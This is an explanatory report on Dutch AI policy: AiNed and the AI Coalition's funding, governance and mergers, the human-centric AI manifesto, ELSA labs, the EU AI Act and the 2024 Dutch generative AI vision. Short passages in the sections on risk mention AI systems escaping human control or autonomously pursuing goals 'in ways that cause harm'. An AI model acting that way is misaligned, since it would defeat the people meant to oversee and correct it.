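# AiNed, the Netherlands AI Coalition and Dutch policy on human-centric AI and the EU AI Act

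## What are AiNed and the Netherlands AI Coalition?

The Netherlands AI Coalition (Nederlandse AI Coalitie, or NL AIC) is a public-private partnership of companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups that promotes the development and use of artificial intelligence in the Netherlands. AiNed is the multi-year investment programme that came out of the coalition. The Dutch state pays for it through the National Growth Fund, which supports projects meant to raise long-term economic growth. Since 1 January 2025 the two have worked as one organisation, the AI Coalition for the Netherlands (AIC4NL). Both have promoted human-centric AI (*mensgerichte AI*), meaning AI designed and used to serve people and public values.

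### Launch and membership

The coalition started on 8 October 2019, the day the Dutch cabinet launched its Strategic Action Plan for AI. The plan set out one overall approach to AI, with about 45 million euros a year in public investment. Dutch policy at the time aimed to seize the economic and social opportunities of AI and to protect the public interests at stake. *Fiche 1*, the Dutch government's 2021 assessment for parliament of the European Commission's AI plans, described the coalition as a way to pool the country's work on research, innovation and skills. By then the coalition had more than 450 participants from business, science, government and education.

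That number is somewhat uncertain. The Government of the Netherlands counted "more than 250 participants" in its April 2021 announcement, *Innovative projects given additional €1.35 billion boost*, while NL AIC put the number at over 400 when it welcomed the same news. An old figure or a different way of counting could explain the gap.

According to the trade publication Computable, the founders were the employers' federation VNO-NCW, the small-business association MKB-Nederland, the ministry of Economic Affairs, the research organisation TNO and companies such as Philips, Ahold Delhaize and IBM. A blog on the launch, *Innovation, Quantum-AI Technology & Law*, also lists Rabobank, KLM, Delft University and the police. NL AIC organised its participants into eighteen working groups, thirteen on areas of application such as health care and five on what it called building blocks, including data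 sharing and human-centric AI.

### The ministry on every side

The Ministry of Economic Affairs helped found and fund the coalition. NL AIC's *Pilot programme for learning communities centred on AI* mentions a "kick-starting budget" from the ministry, which covered most of an 850,000-euro pilot. The cabinet put the total public contribution to the partnership at 23.5 million euros. Only ministries could submit proposals in the Growth Fund's first round in 2021, so the ministry submitted AiNed together with the coalition. The minister of Economic Affairs also managed the fund, jointly with the minister of Finance.

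An independent committee advised on which applications to fund. In their letter to parliament, the *Brief van de ministers van Economische Zaken en Klimaat en Financiën* (2021), the two ministers wrote that they made no substantive assessment of their own. They checked only that the committee's choices did not conflict with cabinet policy and adopted its advice in full.

That is a reasonable safeguard for grants, but it does not cover policy advice. A ministry that belongs to the coalition can help shape a position in a working group and later receive that position as outside advice. This makes influence hard to trace, because a phrase that appears in both a coalition paper and a government paper could have started in either. For example, AiNed set out to remove five bottlenecks: innovation, the knowledge base, the labour market, society and data sharing. NL AIC writes that the coalition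 listed them, while the fund's advisory committee, the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds, traced them to the national AI strategy in its *Rapport eerste beoordelingsronde* (2021). Both may be right, because the coalition and the government's action plan appeared on the same day.

### Where the money went

The applicants planned AiNed in three phases and asked the Growth Fund for 1,050 million euros, including 345 million for a two-year first phase. Only that first phase went to the committee. The applicants forecast that AiNed would add 1.6 percent to Dutch GDP in 2030. The government's economic bureau CPB and the research firm SEO both called this an overestimate, mainly because the applicants had counted the effect of AI on the whole economy instead of the effect of their programme. SEO estimated 0.12 to 0.15 percent for all three phases. NL AIC still cited the 1.6 percent as a potential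 gain when it celebrated the award.

The ministers' letter of 9 April 2021 divided the award of up to 276 million euros into 44 million granted outright, 44 million that depended on progress in the first year, and 188 million in reserve, for which the applicants had to submit a better plan. They did so a year later, and the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds, in *AiNed* (2022), advised granting 116.5 million of the reserve and letting the other 71.5 million lapse. With the two sums of 44 million, that makes 204.5 million, which is the budget that NL AIC gives for the programme. The published figure of 276 million is the maximum for the same award before the committee's second review.

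The 204.5 million figure is also out of date. In July 2024 the minister of Economic Affairs told parliament, in the *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2024), that AiNed would get 28.5 million of the conditional 44 million. The remaining 15.5 million went back to the fund. Subtracting that from 204.5 million leaves 189 million.

| Date | Granted | Conditional | In reserve | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
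| April 2021 | 44 | 44 | 188 | 276 |
| April 2022 | 160.5 | 44 | 0 | 204.5 |
| July 2024 | 189 | 0 | 0 | 189 |

*Growth Fund money for AiNed, in millions of euros.*

*AiNed en Applied AI Learning Communities*, published by the European Commission, gives a third figure of about 60 million euros from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. It is unclear whether this is part of the 204.5 million or additional to it. The Commission lists fellowships for AI researchers, four grants for research and development projects, and six "learning communities", in which companies and colleges train staff together. AiNed runs all three kinds of activity under its Growth Fund plan, and the Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO), which pays out the grants, labels one of the learning communities a Growth Fund project. It is therefore fairly likely, though not certain, that the EU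 money covers part of the same spending, so the two figures can't reliably be added to get a budget of 264.5 million.

Most of the money is for training and research. Of the 116.5 million that the committee released in 2022, 49.8 million was for training and skills and 41.2 million for the knowledge base. Another 20 million was for networks, for which the applicants had requested 57.7 million. The remaining 5.5 million was for one "chain project", a large attempt to get AI working across a whole system such as the energy grid. The applicants had asked for six of these, plus some exploratory ones, but the committee wanted to see one work first. It also refused to fund a one-day course for 35,000 people because a free-standing national AI course already existed.

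The 2024 decision was similar. In its *Advies voorwaardelijke toekenningen en reserveringen* (2024), the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds supported 9 million for fellowships, 10 million for European programmes, 1.5 million for running costs and 8 million for the ELSA labs, which study the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI applications. It rejected 15 million for three new "system breakthrough" projects because the applicants had not described their aims.

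### The quarrel over governance

In 2021 the committee rated AiNed's strategic case and likely economic effect "high", but the quality of its plan and governance only "average". The proposal had four clusters and twelve instruments, and was backed by a coalition of hundreds of participants. Every expert the committee consulted saw a risk that the programme would be hard to control. The committee also doubted that the Netherlands could join the leading group of AI countries even if the programme succeeded completely, and considered keeping up with other countries a success in itself.

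The committee mainly demanded a board independent of the coalition. The applicants had offered two models, a separate foundation or a steering group run largely by ministries. The committee preferred the foundation and called the steering group unsuitable. It argued that because the coalition was so broad, someone had to be able to make sharp choices, including stopping a failing project. The research council NWO warned that if a small board alone picked the people who judged applications, the programme might stop being open to outsiders. The committee accepted this and asked for a balance between decisiveness and openness. It also wanted stricter ethical requirements for funded projects than "comply or explain", which lets a project depart from a standard if it gives its reasons.

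The coalition said it would take the criticism of its governance into account, as Research Professional News reported in *Dutch artificial intelligence coalition says it will take on board criticism*, and it did so on the structure. By April 2022 the committee found the governance well worked out and trusted the people in charge. In June 2022 RVO's *Besluit tot verlening subsidie* awarded a subsidy for programme management to a separate AiNed foundation, the model the committee had wanted.

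The applicants conceded much less on focus. The committee had asked them to start with one or two areas of application and a limited number of regional hubs. They proposed four areas and kept all seven hubs, arguing that spreading AI widely requires centres across the country. The committee accepted the argument about hubs but still found the programme fragmented, which was partly why the chain projects and the networks were cut back.

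### From NL AIC to AIC4NL

On 1 January 2025, NL AIC and AiNed merged into AIC4NL. Computable reports that the stated aim was to have more effect on the responsible development and use of AI. The new organisation argued that this required many more Dutch companies to adopt AI, and that the Netherlands also needed new AI companies with an international outlook. It wanted regional hubs and national working groups to reinforce each other. *The AI Coalition for the Netherlands*, a page by the partner organisation Tomatoworld, describes the result as "a single mission, a single strategy and a single organisation".

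AiNed, which had a fixed budget, and the coalition, which had hundreds of participants, may also have had a financial motive for sharing an office, though this is an inference. The Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds reported in its *Jaarverslag 2024* that politicians had redirected the budget for the Growth Fund's fourth and fifth rounds and that the fund would hold no new ones. The second and third phases of the original AiNed plan, worth about 700 million euros, therefore had no round left to enter.

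In 2021 the committee advised that the board that spends the money should be independent of the coalition, whose members apply for it. Four years later the programme and the coalition merged into one organisation, which seems at odds with that advice. Separate rules on who decides about grants could preserve the board's independence, and RVO, a government agency, still issues grant decisions itself. Computable's report on the merger does not discuss the board's independence.

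Both halves of the organisation still appear to be active in 2026. The government's 2021 assessment dated the AiNed programme to 2021–2027, and AIC4NL's *AI Coalition for the Netherlands* refers to an agenda for 2025–2027 built on wider reach, societal issues and technological change. The last dated signs of activity are from December 2025. On 12 December, RVO awarded a grant to Windesheim, a university of applied sciences, for a learning community on AI in manufacturing (*Besluit tot verlening subsidie*, 2025). Later that month, an OECD analyst updated the programme's entry in the OECD's policy database, *AiNed* (2025), which lists the programme as active.

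### The EU AI Act in brief

The European Commission was preparing the AI Act while AiNed waited for its first money. It presented the proposal on 21 April 2021, twelve days after the ministers' letter about the Growth Fund. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in all member states. Most of its rules depend on what people use an AI system for, and they get stricter as the possible harm grows.

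The top tier is a short list of banned practices, including social scoring, manipulation that causes people significant harm, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The Act also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as the search for a missing person.

High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy obligations. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because it has a use listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness or border control. Before selling such a system, a provider must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and make sure a human can oversee it. Public bodies must, in most cases, assess the system's effect on fundamental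 rights before using it.

Transparency duties cover some systems whether or not they are high-risk. For instance, people have a right to know that they are talking to a chatbot, and whoever publishes a deepfake has to disclose that it is artificial.

The Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which negotiators added after the 2021 proposal. All developers of these models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document how the model works. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce "systemic risk", report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Systemic risk means large-scale harm from such models, for example to public health or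 security, and the Act's preamble also mentions problems of human control. The rules on systemic risk are the part of the Act that comes closest to covering catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass harm or escapes human control.

The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its rules for new general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk requirements take effect later. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

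## What did the coalition mean by human-centric AI, and why did it see an advantage in it?

The main source for the coalition's idea of human-centric AI is *Mensgerichte Artificiële Intelligentie*, a manifesto that NL AIC's working group on the subject published in August 2023. Irvette Tempelman chaired the group and edited the text with three colleagues. The subtitle describes it as a "renewed" call, which implies an earlier version, probably from before 2023, when the philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek was still a member. The editors give Verbeek special thanks and base their central idea on a 2019 book by Verbeek and D. Tijink about "guidance ethics" (*begeleidingsethiek*).

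The manifesto does not define human-centric AI in one line, and "What is human-centric AI?" is among the questions its editors ask readers at the end. The research council NWO was more precise because it needed a criterion for awarding grants. *Announcement of NGF Call for Proposals* (2023), published by the industry network Holland High Tech, reprints NWO's wording, which says that human-centric innovations protect public values and constitutional rights, respect human rights and strengthen them where possible, and "can also count on public support". The last condition concerns what people accept, which may differ from what is good for them.

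### Ethics from within

The working group starts from the claim that AI changes how people think and perceive, as writing and printing did before it. A search engine shapes a user's picture of the world, and an expert system gives a doctor or judge a framework for a decision. Some algorithms also learn, and so develop in ways their programmers did not foresee. The working group therefore sees the important question as how people and AI can work together well, not whether AI may replace people.

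The working group therefore wants ethics to operate "from within" (*van binnenuit*) and help decide what to build as well as what to forbid. Many people instead picture ethics as a medical review committee, which stands outside a study and rules on whether it may go ahead. In the working group's approach, the people involved take one concrete system and work out what it and its data could do to individuals and society. They identify the values at stake and incorporate them into the design, the setting where the system will run and the way people use it. After the launch they keep checking the system and must be able to intervene.

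The approach has a practical advantage over review by a committee that sees only a finished plan, because changes are easier to make while the design is still open. Its weakness is that people inside a project rarely have much reason to stop it. Whether this matters depends on whether outside checks remain, and the manifesto is inconsistent on that point. In one passage, ethics should come from within and "not only" from outside, but the recommendation to companies leaves out the "only".

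The seven recommendations are:

1. Start from social problems such as poverty, loneliness and exclusion from work, and share knowledge about them openly.
2. Companies should commit to responsible innovation and work with ethicists and civil society groups from the design stage.
3. Universities and research institutes should update their integrity standards, compile datasets fairly and use explainable algorithms.
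4. Government should adapt the law to AI, with room for experiment, and support ethical reflection in the places where people use it, including government itself.
5. Citizens and professionals who live and work with AI should have a voice in its ethics, alongside the intellectuals and organisations that dominate the debate.
6. Developers should take account of the energy and raw materials that AI consumes, and use AI to understand and tackle climate problems.
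7. Responsible applications, including commercial ones, should reach everyone.

None of these has a budget, a deadline or a body to check compliance, so they are closer to a statement of intent than to a policy proposal.

The coalition had already tried something like the fifth recommendation. Around 2022 it organised an "AI Parade" of public conversations in libraries, with a target of one million citizens. Náhani Oosterwijk, who coordinated the working group, said in Computer Weekly's *Netherlands coalition aims to demystify artificial intelligence* that the organisers wanted to hear from citizens as well as inform them. The parade was also partly advertising. Stefan Leijnen, a professor of AI who coordinated the coalition's research and innovation group, said in the same article that citizens needed to see that AI "holds much promise".

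### The competitive argument

In 2019 the coalition mainly argued that the Netherlands had to adopt AI quickly. Its *Actieagenda NL AI Coalitie* (2019) said that the first parties to use AI gain the most and that the rest often cannot catch up, so falling behind was "no option". The agenda also mentions a human-centric approach, as something the European Commission had asked of member states in 2018. The founders themselves saw cooperation as a Dutch strength. VNO-NCW's *Algoritmen die werken voor iedereen*, the coalition's founding paper, credited cooperation with making the Netherlands the sixteenth economy in the world.

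By 2023 the working group had turned human-centric AI into a competitive position. It describes Europe as a "third way" between the capitalist approach of Western "Big Tech" and centralised state control in the East. The group says the Netherlands could be a core player because it has good AI research, successful companies and the "polder model", the Dutch habit of consulting everyone involved until they agree. It also claims that Dutch research on responsible innovation and the ethics of technology holds a top position in the world. Its evidence is a newspaper article by the Delft ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven and Verbeek, who was a member of the group until 2022.

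Tempelman adds that Europe lags behind the United States and China in developing AI and so has only a limited ability to "slam on the brakes" (the translation in NL AIC's English summary), but that it can commit fully to responsible, human-centric AI.

Some academics also supported the argument under their own names. In *Nederland, pak die kans met kunstmatige intelligentie*, Hoos, Verheij and van den Hoven (2020) urged the Netherlands to invest heavily and responsibly in AI at once. They thought Europe could lead in regulating AI and so help steer the technology.

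The argument doesn't explain why customers would prefer responsible AI, only why Europe might choose it and why the Dutch might be good at it. On sales, the manifesto says only that ethical design does not stand in the way of a healthy business model, which means that companies can afford it but not that it will bring them customers. The group hints at a stronger case when it writes that an application with untraceable training data is unsuitable for professional use. Hospitals and public bodies might pay more for a system they can inspect. But the AI Act imposes many of the same requirements on every company that sells in the EU, which makes it harder to stand out by meeting them.

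Tempelman's remark about braking is also only partly right. A European pause would not have stopped American or Chinese developers, but Europe can forbid particular uses of AI on its own territory, wherever the system was made, and the AI Act does so.

In its analysis of the AiNed application, the economic bureau CPB (2021) had already written that the market would not automatically take up the development of human-centric AI, and that knowledge about the ethical, legal and social side of AI is useful to society but hard to turn into money. This is a good reason for a subsidy, but it fits badly with the competitive case because it gives little reason to expect companies to earn more. The two positions are compatible if the gains go to the country as a whole, for example through greater public trust, or if companies need public money only for an early period.

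CPB was not persuaded by the fear of falling behind either. It accepted that foreign suppliers may work to different standards on privacy, but wanted the applicants to explain why buying foreign AI was not an option. It also pointed out that not every market is winner-takes-all. Fraud detection, for example, has to fit the individual bank, which leaves room for latecomers.

### Which risks the manifesto covers

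The manifesto mostly deals with risks from AI systems in ordinary use. It covers biased algorithms and data, liability for decisions people make with AI, explainability, and security, including resistance to hostile use. It also discusses the exclusion of groups of people, AI's effect on democracy and its harm to the environment. It gives predictive policing and military decision-making as examples of AI's influence on society.

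The editors give catastrophic risk only half a sentence. They write that some people experience AI as "a threat to humanity" because computers now do things that only humans could do before, often better and faster. They reply that humans bear final responsibility for the time being, then move on to what AI will mean for pathologists and journalists. This treats the threat as a worry about being replaced at work. The editors do not discuss an AI system that escapes human control, and they come closest to discussing AI as a means of mass harm when they mention hostile use, with "dual use" in brackets.

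The brevity is striking for August 2023, after public calls that spring to pause the training of the largest models. Tempelman's remark about brakes was probably a response to those calls. Still, only one of the coalition's eighteen working groups wrote the manifesto, so it doesn't prove that the whole coalition neglected the subject.

Two other coalition statements suggest the same. The English summary leaves out the line about a threat to humanity. Leijnen told Computer Weekly that people could adopt AI so wholeheartedly that they became blind to its risks, or try to stop it out of fear. He said both would end in "a rude awakening" because the development "will not be stopped or reversed". If AI's progress is a given, the task is to use it well, and the question of whether anyone should build the most powerful systems hardly comes up. That question was also remote for Dutch companies, since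 the consultancy Ecorys found as late as December 2025 that none of them could train the next generation of frontier models.

### ELSA labs

The coalition tried to put ethics from within into practice mainly through ELSA labs. Each lab had to include a university, and the coalition also wanted companies, public bodies and citizens to join. NL AIC set the goals a lab had to meet to earn the coalition's quality label, but it did not own the labs. At the time of the Computer Weekly article, 22 labs had the label.

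Oosterwijk gave the example of a lab on how AI could improve night care for people with multiple mental disabilities, so that nurses would not have to check or handle them in the middle of the night. Residents would sleep better and staff would make fewer rounds.

In such a case, the same design raises ethical, legal and social questions. A system that watches people sleep would collect intimate data about residents who may be unable to consent. It could miss an emergency, and someone would have to be liable. A care provider might also use it as a reason to cut night staff. A review committee would judge these problems once the plan was ready, but in a lab, nurses, relatives, lawyers and engineers could deal with them earlier, for instance by choosing a motion sensor instead of a camera. Residents have the most at stake, but giving them a real say would be the hardest part to arrange, as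 they may be the least able to speak for themselves.

Public bodies set the questions in the first funding round. NWO and the coalition launched that call under the title "Human-centred AI for an inclusive society", and it produced five labs. The National Growth Fund financed the second call, which Holland High Tech announced in January 2023 with a budget of about 8 million euros for an expected four projects. At least half of the labs had to work on questions from companies developing AI products, processes or services for the market. According to the announcement, this was because the money came from a fund for economic growth, so the research was meant to be useful to companies.

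This changes who decides which problems are worth studying. A company is likely to ask how to bring a product to market responsibly, while a municipality or a patients' group may ask whether anyone needs the product. The second call is no less ethical for this, since companies build many of the systems in question and ethics from within is meant to reach the builders.

The labs were also a small part of AiNed, accounting for 24 million of the 345 million euros (7 percent) requested for the first phase in the original application. CPB found that the selection criteria for the larger projects with companies did not address social effects beyond a "comply or explain" clause. Ethics was at risk of becoming a separate research line, which is close to the opposite of what the working group wanted. The applicants improved on this, and in 2022 the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds saw that they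 were taking the labs' results into account in new activities.

Two years later, the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds thought that the labs had become more important as the technology grew more complex. Its concern was now that the new plans seemed to concentrate on the legal aspects of AI, and it asked the applicants to keep considering the ethical and social aspects too. A shift towards legal questions is understandable, since the AI Act was about to enter into force, but complying with a law is a narrower aim than the manifesto's.

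### Has responsibility paid off?

There is no good evidence yet that human-centric AI has given Dutch companies an advantage. The forecasts of AiNed's effect on GDP covered the whole programme. To test the competitive argument, someone would have to compare similar companies that did and did not work this way, and see whether the first group sold more, exported more or won more public contracts.

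AiNed planned to measure its results. By April 2022 it had started a baseline measurement and drawn up a method for tracking social and economic impact with TNO, Statistics Netherlands (CBS) and the information company RELX. The Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds found the method convincing. Part of that work appears in CBS's *Dutch AI monitor 2024*, which covers companies that produce or use AI, AI education and the demand for workers with AI skills. Those figures can be used to tell whether AI is spreading, but not whether responsible AI does better than other AI, and CBS describes the data for quantifying AI's impact as patchy.

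A broader evaluation, covering the National Growth Fund, began in March 2026. According to Dialogic's *Midterm evaluation National Growth Fund* (2026), the research firm is combining existing interim evaluations of 18 of the fund's 48 ministry-run projects, mainly to assess whether the fund is starting to achieve its intended effects. The final report is due in autumn 2026. Even a favourable result would provide little evidence about whether ethics gave anyone a commercial advantage.

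The 2024 advice of the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds comes closest to an official endorsement. The committee was "convinced" that the ELSA labs contribute to the country's long-term earning capacity, but it gave no figure for that contribution.

### The 2025 investment plans and their critics

In November 2025 the cabinet still presented AiNed to parliament as a way to promote responsible and human-centric AI, in an assessment published by the Staten-Generaal (2025). By then the debate had shifted to large investments, and AIC4NL had published a position paper. In December the cabinet cited the paper to support the view that the Netherlands must invest in AI infrastructure to stay competitive, resilient and innovative.

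On 12 December a group of academics and civil society representatives objected to this kind of plan in an open letter to politicians, *Thoughtfully Shaping Our Digital Future* (Zaga, Guest, Dobbe and colleagues, 2025). The letter named the AIC4NL paper, the AI Delta Plan and a study for the state investment company Invest-NL. The group wrote that such plans often start from assumptions that "lack scientific evidence", and that the plans only partly reflect public values. In their view, most companies had yet to see the promised productivity gains, the financing of the AI industry was risky, and the returns would go to a few investors while society bore the losses. They also objected that the plans sought deregulation, with changes to dismissal law, the removal of intellectual property rights and faster licensing.

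The charge is hard to apply to AIC4NL in particular, because the signatories treat the three plans as one, quote none of them and do not say which plan contains which proposal. The plans may also differ a good deal. In the Invest-NL study, Leijnen rejects a race with the United States and China for ever larger language models, according to *Netherlands should bet on next-gen and energy-efficient AI*, a summary by NOM, the northern Dutch development agency. Leijnen looks for a Dutch advantage in good data, energy-efficient technology, reliable infrastructure and specialist knowledge. That list does not include ethics, which was the basis of the advantage in 2023.

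The signatories and the 2023 working group both want to start from social problems instead of technology, and to involve the people affected in design. They disagree about outside control. The working group wanted laws with room for experiment and relied on ethics inside projects. Zaga and colleagues want an end to unregulated experiments in public spaces, better-funded regulators, a public AI council and a scientific check of claims about AI before the state spends money on them. That last demand addresses the weakness of the competitive argument, which is that nobody had tested it. They don't base their case on catastrophic risk either. They use "systemic risks" to mean damage to sectors such as education and health care, including the loss of skills and critical thinking.

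A week after the letter, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken informed parliament about the "AI factory" in Groningen, a supercomputer and expertise centre that will cost just over 200 million euros. A footnote cites all three of the criticised plans and a report by Peter Wennink as evidence that investment in AI infrastructure is necessary. The ministers did not discuss the objections. They wrote that the subsidy for the factory would go to a consortium of five organisations, including AIC4NL. The ministers therefore cited the coalition in support of public investment, some of which would go to a group it belonged to. The footnote does not show that the coalition's paper influenced the decision, since the EU had already approved its share of the funding by October.

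## How did the coalition feed into the government's vision on generative AI?

On 17 January 2024 the Dutch government published its vision on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or computer code). NL AIC helped organise public meetings for the vision and reportedly had a seat on its sounding board. This shows that the coalition had access to the process, but not that it wrote any of the text.

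### The making of the vision

In April 2023, about four months after the launch of ChatGPT, a large majority of the House of Representatives adopted a motion by MPs Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski asking for an overall vision on new AI products. The Dutch government responded with *The government-wide vision on Generative AI of the Netherlands*, which it developed through numerous meetings in fields such as health care, education, the labour market and public administration.

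Computable reports that a working group involved several ministries and the associations of provinces and municipalities to make the vision's perspective as broad as possible. The government also worked with NL AIC to organise several sessions with residents. On 6 September 2023, cabinet members met at the Catshuis, the prime minister's official residence, to discuss how the Netherlands could position itself as a "responsible testing ground" for generative AI. The coalition's manifesto, published the month before, had made a similar case for responsibility as a national position, so it may have influenced the discussion.

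The sounding board, which reportedly had nine members, included NL AIC, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the trade union federation FNV and the employers' federation VNO-NCW. VNO-NCW had helped found the coalition, so the two were not fully independent of each other, but a union federation and a digital rights group could be expected to argue for different things. The coalition may have had a subtler influence through organising the residents' sessions, because organisers help decide who comes and what they talk about. Drafts with the coalition's comments would be much better evidence of its influence than a list of members.

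The Rathenau Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society and advises parliament, had a more visible influence on the vision than the coalition did. The vision's chapters on impact and principles cite the institute's 2023 study of generative AI in nine footnotes, but cite no publication by the coalition. The Dutch government also adopted the institute's warning that existing and planned policy might not be enough for generative AI.

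### Principles and roles

The vision rests on four principles:

1. People develop and apply generative AI safely.
2. They do so equitably, which covers lawfulness, equal opportunity, non-discrimination and transparency.
3. Generative AI serves human welfare and safeguards human autonomy.
4. It contributes to sustainability and prosperity.

The vision has six lines of action: collaborating, monitoring developments, shaping and applying the law, increasing knowledge and skills, innovating, and supervising and enforcing. Many of the actions were already under way. The cabinet had no money yet for some of the new ones, and promised only to explore them and pass the results to the next government.

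The government's vision mentions NL AIC mainly as an existing initiative, citing its work on socially responsible applications, its ELSA labs and its free AI course. The government also gives the coalition's AI Parade "an important role" in the continuing public debate, possibly with an expansion into schools, but three ministries are responsible for that action, not the coalition.

AiNed's task is more economic. Under the vision, it is meant to make the Netherlands a leading AI country, strengthen the economy and promote a "people-oriented" use of AI. From 2024 it was also to start innovation labs, which are partnerships meant especially for small firms, start-ups and scale-ups.

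### Whose words are they?

The term "human-centric AI" is not prominent in the vision, which mostly refers to a "values-driven" approach and "responsible" AI. The term is more prominent in the Dutch government's accompanying *Cover letter for the (government-wide) vision on generative AI* (2024), where the ministers start from the assumption that generative AI is "human-centered" and meets public values at all times. They also describe AiNed's aims as "human-centered".

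The manifesto's competitive argument is easier to recognise in the government's vision. The cabinet wrote that its values-driven approach gave the Netherlands a chance to lead in Europe and globally, and that protecting European values and stimulating innovation could go together.

Officials could have taken all of this wording from older government policy, without the 2023 manifesto. In its 2019 action plan, the Dutch government already wanted to present the country as a leader in AI applications that serve people and society, and chose an inclusive approach that puts people at the centre. The vision itself lists other sources, namely two digital strategies from November 2022 and the EU's coordinated plan on AI. The 2019 plan already names NL AIC as a partner, so it does not show whether the government or the coalition had the idea first.

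The vision also recommends guidance ethics, the method on which the manifesto builds, and mentions it in the same sentence as the AI Parade. It credits the method to ECP, a Dutch platform for the information society, and links to ECP's page. The coalition and the government could therefore each have taken the method from ECP.

The two texts differ on outside control. The manifesto contrasts its approach with a review committee that rules on a finished plan. The vision requires something closer to this when the government itself uses generative AI. Before each new use, an organisation must assess the effects on privacy and fundamental rights and submit the results to its chief information officer and data protection officer for advice. Central government staff may not use tools that the government has no contract for, such as the public version of a chatbot, if this risks breaking the law,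 unless the provider and user can show that they comply with it. The cabinet also made supervision and enforcement a separate line of action.

### Severe risks

The vision is much more specific about severe risks than the manifesto. It warns that generative AI could find weaknesses in computer code and carry out large cyberattacks without human intervention, and that it could help malicious people create new biological viruses. A footnote, citing a safety test by the AI company Anthropic, explains that the biotechnology already exists but AI could give more people the knowledge to plan an attack with it. The vision also says that AI systems might pursue goals more or less autonomously "in ways that cause harm".

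Under the safety principle, the Dutch government also pointed out that modern models are black boxes, so nobody can predict when one will behave undesirably or verify that it has adopted the objectives its developers gave it. This is one of the central problems of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The government expected the problem to become more serious once models act or make decisions independently.

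The government also expected models to improve fast. Its vision cites estimates that each year the computing power used for training grows fourfold and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient. Together, these amount to a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power.

All this takes up very little of the text. The chapter on risks has only one sentence on each of the severe dangers, while jobs and market power have their own sections.

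| Risk | Space in the chapter on risks | An action that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A paragraph | A government team develops tools for testing models |
| Privacy | A paragraph | Teaching citizens to protect their data |
| Jobs | A section | A study by the Social and Economic Council |
| Market power | A section | 13.5 million euros for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model |
| Autonomous cyberattacks | A sentence | Security agencies build up technical knowledge |
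| Help in making viruses | A sentence and a footnote | A call for audits of advanced models before release |
| Harmful pursuit of goals | A sentence | Research on how models work |

*How the 2024 vision treats seven risks.*

The actions are somewhat less lopsided. The first four lines contain 46 actions, each linked to one or more principles. Twelve are linked specifically to safety and 22 to equity, while nine serve all four principles. Most of the twelve concern everyday safety, such as guidelines for civil servants or the fight against disinformation. Three address severe risks more directly: cyber resilience, research to make models more interpretable, and international rules for advanced models. None of the 46 deals specifically with biological weapons.

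Counting actions has its limits, because work and income gets far more space but its section contains only one action, the council's study. The bigger weakness is that the boldest measure against severe risks depended on agreement with the countries whose companies built advanced models. The ministry of Foreign Affairs was to argue abroad for audits before such models were released and for rules on publishing model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, but the vision gives no deadline for this. International rules were still a sensible aim for the Netherlands, since Dutch companies did not build such models.

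The rules on weights are also in tension with the government's preference for open-source software in its own procurement. Open models are easier to inspect, but the vision acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards once the weights are public. It says only that transparency should not come at the expense of safety, and does not specify which models would be too dangerous to publish.

The vision's use of the phrase "systemic risk" could also mislead a reader who knows the AI Act. It mostly refers to disruption of society, for example through greater inequality, rapid changes in the labour market or shifts in military power. The vision uses the Act's narrower sense only when it summarises the Act.

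MPs who read only the cover letter's summary of the risks would have missed the most severe ones, namely viruses, autonomous cyberattacks and systems that pursue harmful goals. The summary covers bias, disinformation, privacy, jobs, market power and energy use, and mentions systemic risks such as the disruption of vital processes.

In written questions published by the Dutch House of Representatives, MPs from one party called the vision not very concrete on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks). They asked whether the government was developing a strategy for it. The vision had said little about such AI beyond stating that there was no scientific consensus that it was in sight, and that Dutch and other EU companies lacked the resources to compete with those trying to build it.

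The cabinet had also promised to explore a top-level advisory body or "rapid response team" on AI. In December 2025 the signatories of the open letter on AI investment were still asking for one.

### From values to competitiveness

By late 2025 AI had become part of Dutch industrial policy. In a letter to parliament that autumn, the government noted that it had named digital services, and AI in particular, among six markets it wanted to strengthen. It promised companies, researchers and public bodies easier access to supercomputers, knowledge and data.

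The coalition's role also became more practical than in the 2024 vision, where its main task was to host a public debate. In a November 2025 BNC fiche on the European Commission's plan for AI adoption, the Dutch government still tied AiNed to human-centric AI. It also described six regional innovation hubs, which have helped organisations adopt AI since 2022 through training, test facilities and access to funding. AIC4NL itself is part of the consortium for the AI factory in Groningen, which gives it a share in running public infrastructure. According to the Dutch government, the factory's expertise centre was to start in April 2026 and its supercomputer was to open in late 2027 or early 2028.

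In mid-2026 the Dutch government followed with an international strategy, *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*. It has three goals: a more competitive Dutch and European AI sector, more sovereignty (fewer risky dependencies on foreign suppliers, and secure access to the most advanced models), and responsible and safe use. The strategy builds on the 2024 vision, among other policies, but does not mention AIC4NL or use the word *mensgericht* ("human-centric"). The omission of AIC4NL may mean little, because the strategy covers foreign policy rather than national measures. The change of vocabulary is more significant, because the strategy mostly refers to human rights, democracy and the rule of law where "human-centric" was used before.

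The government's vision keeps the manifesto's competitive argument and improves it. The government wants to present Dutch and European AI abroad as safe, responsible and reliable, and to take a more active part in setting international technical standards. Such standards help determine which products can enter a market, and a company that already meets them saves the cost of adapting. The manifesto never gave this commercial reason for responsible AI.

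The approach works only if other countries adopt standards close to the European ones. The strategy cites South Korea and Brazil as countries that use the AI Act as a reference for their own laws. But it also describes international efforts as fragmented, with the major powers wanting different things and the agreements so far having too little effect.

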